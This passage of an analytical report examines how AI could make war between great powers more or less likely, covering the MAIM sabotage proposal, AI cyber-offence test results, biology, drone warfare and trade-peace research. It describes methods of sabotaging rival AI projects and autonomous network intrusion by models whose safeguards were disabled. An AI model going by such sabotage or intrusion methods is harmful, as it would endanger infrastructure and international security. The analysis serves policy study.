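AI Frontiers considers it very unlikely that any government would let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Political leaders guard their most important decisions, and in China the launch decision belongs to one man, the leader of the Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military to its suppliers found none for AI to make nuclear decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are less sure about weaker nuclear powers. The Soviet Union built a system called "Dead Hand" that partly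 automated retaliation, and a country that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might want something similar.

Even if people stay in charge, AI could leave them less time to decide. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of nuclear attack and choose a response. New hypersonic missiles can use AI to steer around sensors and defences, so radar detects them later. This could cut the time to less than ten minutes. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous ideas in the first days and had time to reject them.

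AI could also make leaders too confident. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that aggressors often go to war because they think a new technology will bring them quick victory. In 1914, Germany expected its railways and weapons factories to help it beat France quickly and then turn on Russia. In Vietnam, American leaders expected helicopters and bombers to defeat the Viet Cong. An attacker with a lead in AI might likewise think it could kill an enemy's leaders or disable its communications before the enemy could respond.

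These examples show that confident predictions of quick victory have often been wrong. They don't show how often leaders with new weapons start wars, because they leave out leaders who had an advantage and never attacked. The United States, for instance, was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can keep the peace by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. They argue that countries fear a rival's bid for superintelligence because the rival may come to dominate everyone else, or may lose control of an AI that then threatens everyone. Other countries would therefore rather stop the project, and a government that knows this has less reason to begin.

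A government would first spy on a rival's AI project. It could then sabotage the project secretly, for example by bribing an insider to tamper with the data or by making chips fail more often. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power station, then missile strikes on the buildings, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect missiles would be unnecessary. They also think a government couldn't easily protect its project, because a large underground datacentre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars.

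They argue that superpowers are already in this position but need to take care to keep it stable. Rivals should agree on what each step means, build large datacentres far from cities and promise not to fortify them. Inspections could show which datacentres only run everyday services. An AI inspector might check a site's code and report only whether the site was breaking the rules, without revealing any secrets.

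Critics have raised several objections to the proposal, the first being that sabotage may not work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work, and Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. A damaged training run can be restarted, and a stolen or copied model can run elsewhere.

Secrecy creates a second problem. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of a training run are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a government that mistakes sabotage for bad luck learns nothing about its rival's resolve, so the attack doesn't deter it from trying again. Engineers could also mistake an ordinary fault for a foreign attack. Mueller points out that saboteurs are hard to deter too, because it is hard to make a credible threat to punish a limited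 or deniable attack.

Governments considering sabotage would also have to guess whether a rival's AI work was dangerous. A government that detects a nuclear launch knows an attack has begun, but a datacentre training a dangerous system may look much like one training a chatbot. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that seems harmless. But they say either might take that risk if it were sure its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, as President Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

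The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. Mutual assured destruction is fairly stable because each side can still retaliate after being hit, so neither needs to strike first. The threat of sabotage loses its value once a project succeeds, so a government that intends to sabotage a rival's project must act early, perhaps while its evidence about the project is still poor. MAIM could therefore discourage states from openly rushing to build superintelligence and still make crises more dangerous.

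### A danger that rivals share

This race differs from earlier ones because the winner could lose control of its AI and be among the victims. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a risk of more than 10 percent if the alternative were falling behind. When Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for acceptable risk at three in a million.

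Fear of this outcome could also bring rivals together. Root (2026) models the race as a game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that adding dangers shared by all players could create conditions for cooperation. Rendall and colleagues recommend joint research on AI safety, since it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. Nuclear rivals already share some interests of this kind. Brundage thinks that, on the whole, the United States and China would each rather the other kept its nuclear weapons secure. But cooperation needs both governments to think that losing control is more likely or worse than losing the race, and the Trump administration has shown little sign of believing this.

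Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that ordinary arms control suits AI poorly. Inspectors can count missiles, but civilian and military AI are often the same software, so inspecting one exposes the secrets of the other. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading countries and companies form a kind of cartel that would require military AI to use distinct hardware or carry verifiable marks. This would ease the security dilemma that Jervis described, because a country could expand its civilian AI without alarming its neighbours. Governments would still have to trust that nobody was using unmarked systems for war.

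Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it. For example, it should prepare to counter a rival's new AI weapons, so that a sudden advance by the rival causes less panic.

### How AI could make war less likely

The simplest reason to hope that AI could make war less likely is economic growth, because a richer country has more to lose. Suppose a war over an island would cost a country 14 percent of its consumption, and its leaders value the island as much as 20 units of consumption. If the country consumes 100 units, a war it is sure of winning costs 14 and seems worthwhile. If AI triples consumption to 300, the same war costs 42, which is more than the island is worth to them.

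This assumes that leaders care about the amount lost. If they care about the percentage, a 14 percent loss seems as bad to the leaders of a rich country as to those of a poor one, and growth makes no difference. AI could also reduce the attacker's losses. Some of the security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would make war less politically damaging for leaders by making fighting seem riskless.

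Better information could also make war less likely. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position between 1945 and 1962, when crises broke out over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps therefore thinks fast, visible progress might be safer than slow progress that is hard to observe. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to forecast how sanctions would hurt their own economies, or how a rival would interpret a blockade. If the rivals' forecasts roughly agreed, each would be less likely to misread the other.

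Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety and have no time to set up the openness that Kreps relies on. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would be better and cheaper than people at almost every valuable task a person can do on a computer. If Brundage is right, the ambiguous period that Kreps fears will be short, but governments will have little time to agree on shared methods of forecasting.

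Knowing more about a rival can also make war more likely. Pruet and colleagues point out that a government may attack because good intelligence convinces it that it will win, or because it has discovered a weakness in the other side's defences. AI that helped only one side discover the other's secrets might therefore encourage a surprise attack.

AI might also help with the commitment problem, the other obstacle to a deal in Fearon's theory. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms agreements and let countries bind themselves to promises. Reliable promises would do more than better forecasts to avert a preventive war, because a declining state fears what its rival will do once the rival is stronger. Nobody has yet shown how a government could make such a promise impossible to break, especially when it controls the AI that would enforce it.

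The last argument for calm is that armies adopt inventions slowly. A speaker on ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, questions the assumption that AGI will arrive at a single moment and transform war immediately. AI may instead keep improving, and governments may take years to adopt each advance. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared slow adoption to a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut. Slow adoption would give rivals time to adjust, but it is less reassuring where AI needs little new equipment, as in cyberattacks.

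### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

Much of this debate assumes that the United States and China would go to war directly over AI or Taiwan. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think this debate neglects smaller wars. In 2024 there were 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Some put great powers on opposite sides. Six outside states are involved in Sudan's civil war, and India and Pakistan now have rival great powers behind them for the first time.

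Kempkey and colleagues estimate the risk of a great-power war by multiplying the rate of smaller wars, the share in which great powers back opposite sides, the share of those that produce a crisis between the great powers, and the share of crises that diplomats fail to defuse. In a hypothetical example, there are 60 smaller wars, great powers back opposite sides in a tenth of them, 2 percent of those lead to a crisis in a given year, and diplomats defuse nine crises in ten. The yearly risk of a great-power war is then 60 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1.2 percent. If diplomats defuse only eight in ten, the risk doubles, so a small loss in the ability to manage crises can matter a great deal.

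No such crisis led to a great-power war during the Cold War. Kempkey and colleagues credit direct communication between the superpowers, hours to decide, and a patron's freedom to hold back or deny involvement when its ally went too far. They think AI could weaken these protections by leaving less time for decisions and spreading convincing fake images. Smaller wars also let great powers test AI weapons, which can speed up the arms race between them. But AI could also help governments verify events and manage crises, and Kempkey and colleagues claim to know only the likely direction of these effects. Their argument also depends on advanced AI reaching the people who fight smaller wars.

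### The facts in dispute

In the example of the country that is behind in AI, the choice between war and peace depends heavily on a few disputed facts. Attacking the rival's datacentres left the country with 25. Suppose the attack might also lead to a nuclear war, which the country values at −500. An abrupt leap by the rival would still leave the country with 10 if its nuclear weapons kept it safe from conquest, but with −100 if the leap also disarmed it. The table shows how likely the country must think a leap is before attacking looks better than waiting.

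| Chance that the attack leads to nuclear war | If its nuclear weapons still protect it after a leap | If a leap would disarm it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 7% |
| 2% | 82% | 15% |
| 5% | It never attacks | 27% |

If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the second column applies, and even a small risk of escalation makes waiting the better choice almost regardless of how fast AI improves. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that AI could provide a strategic monopoly, the third column applies, and a government might attack even if it thought a leap unlikely. Who is right depends on technical questions, such as whether sensors can track submarines and whether decoys and better hiding can keep up with those sensors.

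The pace of AI progress could make war more or less likely, because it determines how likely a leap is. So could the speed at which a country can turn better AI into better weapons. Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether faster progress is safer, but both want governments to be able to see what their rivals are building.

It isn't clear how much rival powers will be able to see of each other's AI development. Training the most capable systems now takes enormous datacentres, and Brundage notes that outsiders can roughly estimate how much computing power a country has but can't easily tell what it is doing with it. Rendall and colleagues expect better methods eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Rivals would then find it harder to verify an agreement or to know what to sabotage, and a government that feared a secret advance would have less evidence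 to reassure it.

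## Does AI help attackers more than producers and defenders?

AI can change the relationship between two rivals without a sudden leap in ability. Existing software can find flaws in other software, design proteins or fly aircraft, and each of these abilities can help people do damage as well as make or protect things. Researchers have the best measurements of how much AI helps attackers, because an attack in a test either works or fails. They know much less about how much AI increases what countries produce or how well it protects them.

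### One ability, two uses

A tool that finds flaws in software is as useful to a thief as to the firm that wrote the program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, warns that AI built for defence can therefore speed up attacks. Giving both sides the same tool still changes the balance between them, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, while the defender has to find nearly all of them.

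*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models of cyberattacks and ground invasions. In these models, growing investment by both sides favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this pattern may help explain the effects of AI that scales up what attackers and defenders already do.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently, each with the same chance p of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p), so the chance of a break-in is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰. In the last column, the defender's chance of finding each flaw stays at 10 percent while the attacker's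 changes.

| Chance of finding a given flaw | Break-in, if both sides search equally well | Break-in, if the defender stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 61% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 9% | Almost certain |

When neither side is good at finding flaws, the attacker rarely finds any. As both improve, the attacker starts to find flaws, usually different ones from those the defender has found. When both find almost all the flaws, few remain for the attacker to use. Ground war can work similarly. A small army can't cover a long frontier, so an invader can go round it, but an army large enough to hold the whole line leaves no gap.

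The last column shows the bad case, which may be common. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defence catches up only if defenders invest in it, which leading technology companies do but many other organisations don't. A hospital or a water company may run outdated software for years.

People also mean different things when they say that AI favours attack. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), they may mean that states are more tempted to attack, that attacks do more damage, that one state can coerce another more easily, or just that attacking takes less effort. AI could make attacks easier and more frequent even if no single attack would persuade a state to give up territory.

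### Breaking into networks

The clearest evidence that AI helps attackers comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two OpenAI models had completed a much harder simulation called Zero Energy (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Without human help, they had to take control of the part of a fictional company's network used for sensitive commercial research. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in.

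Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs could have a true success rate as low as 78 percent. The price matters more than the exact rate, because a government could make ten thousand such attempts for less than $2 million.

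A real attack would be harder. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Security software ran on the network, but no person or AI was there to respond to an intruder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations now rely on. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details.

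Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, said that the result doesn't prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be safer than many real ones.

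Results on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve real software and hardware. The newer model's success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, a level above these three.

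AI's cyber capabilities have also improved faster than the people who measure them expected. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate in February 2026 was 4.7 months, and that later models did better still. The change in estimate raises the implied growth from nearly threefold a year to almost sixfold.

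So far, attackers have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile hackers but not change their aims. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the agency counted 1,831 reported attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. In 88 percent of the incidents at large organisations, the attacker got in through a public-facing application, a deceptive message, a misused account or a remote-access service.

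The trend since then looks worse. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the rise may come from victims getting better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. Without a count of failed attempts, nobody can say whether attackers now succeed more often or only try more often.

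Defenders have the same tools and sometimes get them first. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that officials in two British pilot schemes used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, because they trail the best ones by four to six months. That gives defenders a short head start, which helps an organisation that installs fixes within hours but does almost nothing for one that waits a year.

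The damage from a cyberattack between rival powers would depend on what the intruder did after getting in. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, thinks China is the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Beijing has repeatedly denied such accusations. Cutting the power to a port in the first days of a war over Taiwan could matter a great deal, though no country could hold the island through hacking alone.

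By speeding up repairs, AI could also give a government a reason to use its secret access to a rival's power grid early in a crisis. The government would lose that access once the rival found and fixed the flaw.

### Broken codes and proven code

Some discoveries do harm that no repair can undo. In early December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography the internet relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before AI found them. They don't affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers. The two companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

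The US National Security Agency was less reassuring. It called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

In this case the finders warned the government before announcing anything, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. A hostile government that made the same discovery could say nothing and read its rival's messages for years. Both companies plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. Changing the cryptography protects only what people send afterwards, so a spy agency that recorded old traffic might still be able to read it.

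The companies haven't said which algorithms are weak or what it would take to break them, so outsiders can't yet judge how much an attacker would gain. They also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research.

AI can also produce software without whole classes of flaws. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Claude models wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. A computer can check every step of such a proof. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. Experts once needed 20 person-years to prove the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

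A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size. Of the four common routes into large organisations, proofs would help most against flawed applications and flawed remote-access services. They would help little against deceptive messages or misused accounts, because they can't stop an employee from giving away a password. The 123 libraries are also a tiny part of the software in use.

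The proofs still matter in the long run because they leave fewer flaws to find. In the calculation above, where each side finds half the flaws, the chance of a break-in falls from 94 percent with ten flaws to 25 percent with one. RAND's study of future warfare, summarised in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, gives the same reason for optimism about cyber defence. The study adds that defenders' AI systems also give attackers something new to break into. An intruder who takes over the AI guarding a network may control the whole network.

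In cyber conflict, AI probably favours attackers for now, especially against organisations that are slow to repair their systems. The advantage could reverse if defenders rebuild their software faster than attackers exploit flaws in the existing software. A better test than any published so far would give both sides the same AI and measure how often attackers got into a network that an alert team was defending.

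### Biology

Many researchers expect attackers to have a lasting advantage in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a toxic agent designed with a fairly weak model, for which even a much stronger model might not easily find a cure. A medicine has to work inside a living body without harming it, a constraint that the designer of a poison doesn't face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

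*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A lack of hands-on skill may have held them back more than a lack of knowledge.

The trial can't settle the question, because it was small enough to miss a moderate effect. If half the participants had AI help, and the help raised their success rate from 20 to 30 percent, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about three times in ten. The models tested are also more than a year old, and AI is progressing quickly.

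The participants were also novices, so the result is weak evidence of what AI would add to a government's own weapons programme. A great power already has trained biologists and could make such weapons without AI. It has other reasons to hold back, above all that a contagious disease could spread back to its own population. For relations between the United States and China, the more likely danger from AI in biology is the one Fearon raised, that a small group might do what only states could do before.

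On the productive side, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) showed that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, work for which scientists have usually relied on specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets, and about 11 percent of the designs bound. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

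Designing a molecule that binds to a target is an early step in developing a drug. Suppose the whole process takes ten years and the design takes one of them. If AI makes the design ten times faster, the process still takes 9.1 years. Testing in animals and people takes most of the remaining time, and AI has done less to shorten it.

The measured results so far point the opposite way from the theory, since AI has produced useful designs but has given novices no significant help. But designing a binding protein and helping a novice with laboratory work are too different to calculate a net effect. Researchers would need trials with current models and people who already have laboratory training, and a measure of how much faster AI gets vaccines and treatments to patients.

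### Robots, decoys and numbers

AI's effect on conventional war is harder to test because the important battles haven't happened. RAND's report by Burdette and six colleagues instead examines four contests that shape most fighting: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyberattack against cyber defence.

For decades the United States has preferred a few excellent aircraft to many ordinary ones. The report uses arithmetic that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed around the start of the First World War to show how this preference could fail. If every aircraft in a battle can shoot at any enemy, a side with twice as many aircraft fires twice as many shots and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. Because of these two effects, each side's fighting strength is the quality of its aircraft multiplied by the square of their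 number.

In the report's example, 300 excellent autonomous fighters face 950 cheaper ones, and each excellent fighter is nine times as deadly. The excellent force's strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the cheaper force's is 950² = 902,500. The cheaper force wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference. With 900 cheaper aircraft, the two sides would destroy each other.

The excellent fighters' nine-to-one advantage is not enough to win, because they would destroy nine enemies for each loss only if the numbers were equal. When 300 of them meet 950 enemies, they start by destroying fewer than three for each one they lose, and by the end of the battle they have destroyed 646 and lost all 300.

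In 1945, Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had an advantage of about nine to one over the American P-51 Mustang. The report treats this as roughly the most that either side could hope for against a capable enemy.

Such numbers are useful only to a country that can afford them, and AI can lower the price. A robotic fighter doesn't need a trained pilot, an ejection seat or life support. According to ScienceBlog, China's crewed J-20 costs about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If the same ratio held in the example, the 950 cheap fighters would cost as much as 202 excellent ones, and their side would win while spending a third less than its opponent.

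The result depends on every aircraft being able to shoot at every enemy aircraft. If the excellent fighters could meet their enemies one at a time, strength would be quality multiplied by number, or 2,700 against 950. They would win, losing only about 106 aircraft. Better sensors and longer-range missiles might let them fight this way, and AI can improve both.

Cheap aircraft also have to reach the battle. Small drones can cross the strait between China and Taiwan, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, but they cannot fly the 2,700 kilometres from the American bases on Guam.

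Large numbers of cheap weapons don't clearly favour attack over defence. An army invading Taiwan must cross the strait in ships, which are large, slow and hard to hide, so cheap and accurate drones could help the defenders more. But a surprise attack could use the same drones to destroy aircraft on the ground. Drones would also favour whichever country can make the most of them. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, and its skill at producing them carries over directly to making arms.

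AI can also help one side find forces and the other hide them. It can combine satellite pictures, radar and intercepted signals faster than any human analyst. The RAND report describes "fog of war machines" that would hide forces by controlling decoys, sending fake radio traffic and moving troops when satellites can't see them.

The report gives a mathematical reason to expect that hiding will remain possible. Combining many sensor reports into one correct picture belongs to a class of problems for which no known method is fast in every case, so more computing power can't guarantee an answer in time. The argument is limited because it concerns the hardest cases, and a commander who wants to hit a convoy needs only a good guess about where it is.

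Better hiding would help protect the missiles a country keeps for nuclear retaliation, but it would also help an army preparing a surprise attack. The Allies used fake armies to make the invasion of Normandy easier.

According to the report, AI will probably change military command little. Headquarters and local units each know things the other doesn't. AI can make both smarter without removing that gap, so armies will probably continue to set aims at the top and let units in the field choose their methods.

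The United States used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes in its war on Iran, where it struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). No published figure shows how many targets it would have struck without AI, or how many of the extra strikes achieved anything. The RAND report, which describes its findings as preliminary, mainly concludes that the advantage may go to the army that reorganises itself best, even if a rival has better algorithms.

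Even if AI makes attack easier, a larger advantage for attackers isn't always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they need few arms to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a middling advantage, because they must arm heavily to prevent war and any war they fight is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive.

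If defence now has the advantage between two great powers, the first shifts in the balance towards attack would be the harmful ones. The model's reassuring result for a large attack advantage applies poorly to countries with nuclear weapons, because their wars might not stay small.

### Output and research

AI does speed up ordinary work, but the gains look small beside the results from the cyber tests. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Someone who now finishes 40 hours of work in 33 could do about a fifth more by using the saved time equally well.

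The scientists estimated their own time savings, and Google, which sells AI, helped run the survey. AI helps them think of ideas faster than they can test them. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk.

US productivity figures show no sudden jump. Output per hour in businesses outside farming grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in that quarter, partly because companies spent heavily on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). But a datacentre counts as output when it is built, whether or not the AI inside it ever makes anyone more productive.

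These figures can't show how much AI has added, because no one knows what output would have been without it. They also miss some of the benefits, such as a free answer to a medical question that once needed an appointment. Economists would need several years of data comparing similar firms that did and didn't adopt AI, and the fastest models are too new for that.

The productive gains may also arrive later than the harmful ones, because most production is a chain of steps, and speeding up one step leaves the others as slow as before. A factory needs parts, power, workers and customers, while a saboteur has to disrupt only one of them. But attackers have slow steps too. An army must buy robots, train people to use them and move them to the battle, and a spy who steals a million documents still has to work out which ones matter.

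### How much skill at arms would cancel the gains

The imaginary countries Home and Rival, which divide their combined goods according to their arms, allow a rough comparison. Suppose AI multiplies Rival's skill at making goods by a and its skill at making arms by b, while Home gets no AI. When the decisiveness of conflict is 1, Home ends up worse off only if b is greater than a³. For example, if AI made Rival 2 percent better at making goods, Home would lose only if AI also made Rival more than 6 percent better at making arms.

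The cube overstates how much Rival's progress benefits Home, because in this model Home can claim a share of everything Rival makes. Real countries share in each other's output mostly through trade and copied ideas, so Home's benefit would be smaller, and a smaller military gain by Rival would cancel it.

However, 6 percent is small compared with the improvement in an attack tool that went from failing every time to succeeding every time within a year. But hacking is only one part of military strength, and nobody has measured how large a part. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for measurable indicators of this kind, and tests since then have mostly covered attack.

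Home would normally have AI too. If both countries get better at making arms by the same amount, their shares don't change and neither loses, unless AI also makes a lead in arms more decisive. Lanchester's arithmetic gives some reason to fear that it will. If 1,000 aircraft fight 900 of the same quality to the end, the larger force destroys all 900 and keeps 436. Human pilots usually break off long before that, but robots could keep fighting unless someone ordered them back, so a small lead in numbers could matter much more than it does now.

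## What the evidence says about whether trade prevents war

If AI makes a lead in arms more decisive, it matters more whether the prospect of losing trade can deter rivals from war. Since about 1980, political scientists and economists have tested this by comparing pairs of countries that trade a lot with pairs that trade little, and they have disagreed about the answer for most of that time.

### Why the question is hard

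Most of these studies use a list of "militarised interstate disputes" from Correlates of War, an academic project that records conflicts between states since 1816. The disputes range from threats of force to wars, which the project defines as conflicts that kill at least 1,000 military personnel. For each pair of countries in each year, researchers record whether the two had a dispute and how much they traded.

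Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, counted 536,381 pair-years (one pair of countries in one year) between 1950 and 2000. In 2,390 of them, or 0.45 percent, at least one country displayed or used force against the other, for example by mobilising troops or blockading a port. Only 453 pair-years involved a war.

Conflict reduces trade, so low trade can be a result of fighting instead of a cause. Martin and colleagues estimated that a dispute cuts trade between the two countries by 22 to 38 percent in the same year, and that trade takes about 17 years to recover fully. In some of their estimates, trade was already unusually low in the three years before the dispute, perhaps because firms expected it.

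Friendly countries also trade more. Governments that trust each other sign trade agreements and lower tariffs, and they would probably stay at peace anyway.

Comparisons that ignore distance can hide a peaceful effect of trade. Neighbours trade more because transport is cheap, but they also have borders and minorities to quarrel over. Two countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart had about a 5 percent chance of a dispute each year, roughly ten times the average. In the invented example below, trade cuts the risk by a third among both neighbours and distant countries.

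| Pairs of countries | Trade little | Trade a lot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs of neighbours | 200 pairs, 6% yearly risk | 800 pairs, 4% yearly risk |
| 10,000 distant pairs | 9,000 pairs, 0.3% yearly risk | 1,000 pairs, 0.2% yearly risk |
| All pairs together | 0.4% yearly risk | 1.9% yearly risk |

A researcher who ignored distance would conclude that trade makes conflict more than four times as likely.

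More data and better software don't remove these problems. In United Nations University's *Trade, Not Troops* (2026), the engineer Tshilidzi Marwala describes training neural networks on more than a century of conflict data. Economic interdependence predicted peace better than military strength or alliances did, and Marwala concludes that governments should treat trade as the main source of peace. But trade would also predict peace well if merchants stopped trading when they expected a war.

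### The early dispute

John Oneal and Bruce Russett made the best-known case that trade prevents conflict. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), they studied pairs of countries from 1950 to 1985. For each pair, they calculated trade between the two as a share of each country's national income and used the lower share, because the country that depends less on the trade is freer to use force. They found that pairs with a higher value on this measure had fewer disputes, even after controlling for democracy, alliances, shared borders and relative power.

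Katherine Barbieri had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. She studied 1870 to 1938 and found that pairs of countries with extensive economic ties had more disputes, but that the ties made little difference to whether they went to war.

Part of the disagreement came from different measures of dependence. Barbieri measured trade with a partner as a share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett measured it as a share of the country's income. If a country's trade equals 4 percent of its income and half of that trade is with one neighbour, trade with the neighbour is 50 percent of its total trade but only 2 percent of its income. The country looks very dependent on the neighbour by Barbieri's measure but hardly dependent by Oneal and Russett's. Martin and colleagues add that Barbieri did not allow for distance, which could make trade look dangerous in the way the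 table shows.

Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny raised the problem of reverse causation in *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004). They estimated two equations together, one for the effect of trade on conflict and one for the effect of conflict on trade. They found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. If they were right, earlier researchers who concluded that trade prevents conflict were actually seeing conflict reduce trade.

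Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, reanalysed the data from this study and another that had reached the same result. One had left out distance when explaining conflict, and the other had not properly accounted for the size of countries. Large countries trade more and get into more disputes. Once Hegre and colleagues included size and distance, trade again appeared to reduce conflict.

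They also found the opposite result puzzling because, if fighting damages trade, leaders who ignore the damage must be irrational. This is a good reason to expect trade to have some effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. A rational leader might consider the lost trade minor compared with the territory at stake, or expect a short war in which much of the trade continues.

### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

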